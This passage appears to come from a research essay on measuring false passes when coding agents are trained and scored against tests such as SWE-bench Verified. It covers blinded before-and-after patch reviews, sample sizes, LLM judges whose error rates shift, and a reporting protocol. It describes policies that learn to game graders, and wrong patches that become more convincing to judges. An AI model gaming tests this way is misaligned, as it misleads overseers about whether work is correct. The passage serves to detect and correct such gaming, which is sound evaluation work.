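Their search was also better suited to finding false fails. In one audit, a language model compared each task's instructions with its tests and gold patch without running anything, and a person reviewed what it flagged. In the other, a model examined only failed attempts, so it could not find wrong patches that passed. For the 642 remaining tasks, Dan and colleagues confirmed that the gold patch passes and an empty patch fails. Like the usual admission check, this doesn't show whether the tests would reject a plausible wrong patch.

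The best agent passes 99.4% of these tasks. If a tenth of its passing patches were wrong, it would solve only about 89%. Another agent could write many more correct patches and still score at most 0.6 points higher, so near the top of the benchmark, the share of passing patches that are wrong may be more informative than the pass rate.

### Comparing patches from before and after training

A team can look for the effect of training directly, by counting false passes in samples from the policy before and after training:

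1. Have both versions attempt the same tasks the same number of times. Held-out tasks show whether a habit carries over to new projects, and training tasks show whether the policy repeats mistakes that earned a reward.
2. Draw a random sample of passing patches from each version. Mix the two samples so that reviewers don't know which version wrote a patch.
3. Run every patch on tests that played no part in training, either as the reward or in choosing which version of the policy to keep.
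4. Review the patches that these tests reject, because a new test may be unfair. Also review a random sample of the patches that they accept, because the new tests will miss some errors.
5. Report the false share of passes next to the pass rate, and count undecided patches separately.
6. Repeat the comparison for several training runs with different seeds.

To compare two training methods, such as rewarding a policy with the original tests and with stronger ones, the team checks both final policies in the same way. The tests in step 3 must be new to both runs, because a policy rewarded by the stronger tests may have learned only what those tests check. The re-grading in the SWE-Gym study measured that narrower kind of learning.

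For SWE-bench Verified, a team can use the tests Yu and colleagues published, provided it has not trained on them. The tests cost about $5 per strengthened task to create.

Suppose a team samples 200 passing patches from one version. The new tests reject 30, and reviewers agree that 24 of those are wrong. The reviewers then check 60 of the 170 accepted patches and find six wrong, which suggests about 17 among all 170. The estimated false share is (24 + 17) / 200 = 20.5%. Using the new tests alone would have given 30 / 200 = 15%.

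The false share can also fall because a policy writes fewer wrong patches, as in the earlier example with three policies. To find out whether its remaining mistakes are harder to catch, the team also has to review some failing patches and calculate the false-pass rate.

With small samples, a team can detect only large changes. With 300 passing patches from each version and a false share near 25%, it has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about ten percentage points. Detecting a change of five points takes about 1,200 patches from each version, or more if many of them come from the same tasks. Larger samples can't replace step 6, because two runs of the same method may differ by chance.

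### When a model does the judging

Few teams can review thousands of patches by hand, so many will want a language model to judge them. But the judge's error rate may change as the policy changes.

In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three models judge patches for 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks and compared their verdicts with test results. The patches came from 35 agents, which shared the same basic software but used different models and settings. The judges saw the issue and the patch but could not run code. For the median agent, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash each accepted about 66% of the patches that had failed the tests, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%.

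On the same tasks, the judges also accepted failed patches from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failed patches from the other half. The tests may have wrongly rejected some correct patches, and better agents probably write more of those. But if even part of the difference arises because better agents' wrong patches are more convincing, a policy's scores from a judge could rise during training simply because its wrong patches have become harder to recognise.

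Correcting for the judge's old error rates can make this worse. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct patches and 40% of wrong ones, and 80% of the patches in the sample are correct before training. The judge then accepts 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% of the sample. After training, 80% are still correct, but the wrong ones are more convincing and the judge accepts 60% of them. It now accepts 84% of the sample. The standard correction with the old error rates is

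estimated share correct = (share accepted − 0.4) / (0.9 − 0.4).

This gives 80% before training and 88% after it. The correction doubles the apparent gain from 4 points to 8, although the policy has not improved. In Li's comparisons of successive agent versions, correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

A team should therefore check the judge against human labels on patches from both versions of the policy. Once the team has these labels, the judge may add little. Li found that with 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge's verdicts to the labels narrowed the margin of error by only 5%.

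Judges may do worse still on wrong patches that have passed two sets of tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports an exploratory experiment in which two frontier models were poor at recognising their own wrong programs that had passed MBPP's tests. Even the best reader in the experiment did much worse on these programs than on a weaker model's mistakes. Using a judge from a different model family than the policy is a sensible precaution, but that judge needs the same check.

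### Honest mistakes or deliberate gaming

If the false share is unchanged and the trained policy makes the same kinds of mistakes as before, as in the MBPP runs, training has probably failed to correct them, and the team should improve the tests or labels. If new kinds of false pass appear and trajectories show the agent working to satisfy the grader instead of fixing the bug, the team should stop the run, secure the training environment and discard the affected versions of the policy. Adding a test for each case would not be enough, because the agent could look for another gap in the tests.

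### What to report

*Checking the Checkers* draws on 58 studies to propose a reporting protocol that would make results easier to compare. Several of the items in *Checking the Checkers* apply directly to coding agents:

| What to report | Why it matters for false passes |
|---|---|
| False-pass and false-fail rates on the policy's own patches, at the start and end of training | The policy's mistakes may become easier or harder for the tests to catch |
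| A trusted measure of correctness beside the training reward | The reward can rise without more correct patches |
| The final version of the policy as well as the best one | The best version alone can hide a late decline |
| Several seeds, or another measure of variation | Two runs can differ by chance |
| The grader used for evaluation, named separately from the one used for the reward | The two may miss the same errors |
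| Results for each task or type of task | A few tasks can account for most false passes |

The third item would have mattered in the SWE-Gym study. Zhang and colleagues used 100 tasks to choose the best version from each run. On those 100 tasks, models trained on the original tasks averaged 52.5% at step 30 but 48.0% at step 80, while models trained on the audited tasks ended at 53.0%. The final versions were therefore 5.0 points apart on these tasks, compared with 2.4 points between the selected versions on the main SWE-bench Verified test.

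The protocol doesn't list the false share of passes, but a team can add it with little extra work. For policy B, the team might report a pass rate of 60%, with 25% of those passes false and another 10% undecided. B would then correctly solve between 39% and 45% of the tasks, again ignoring correct patches that the tests reject.

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues appear to have published a false share for their held-out patches. Both groups evaluated their agents on SWE-bench Verified, so if they kept the patches, they could run them on the stronger tests from Yu and colleagues without new training. In the SWE-Gym study, models trained with and without the added tests had the same average score, and this check could show whether they also had the same false share.
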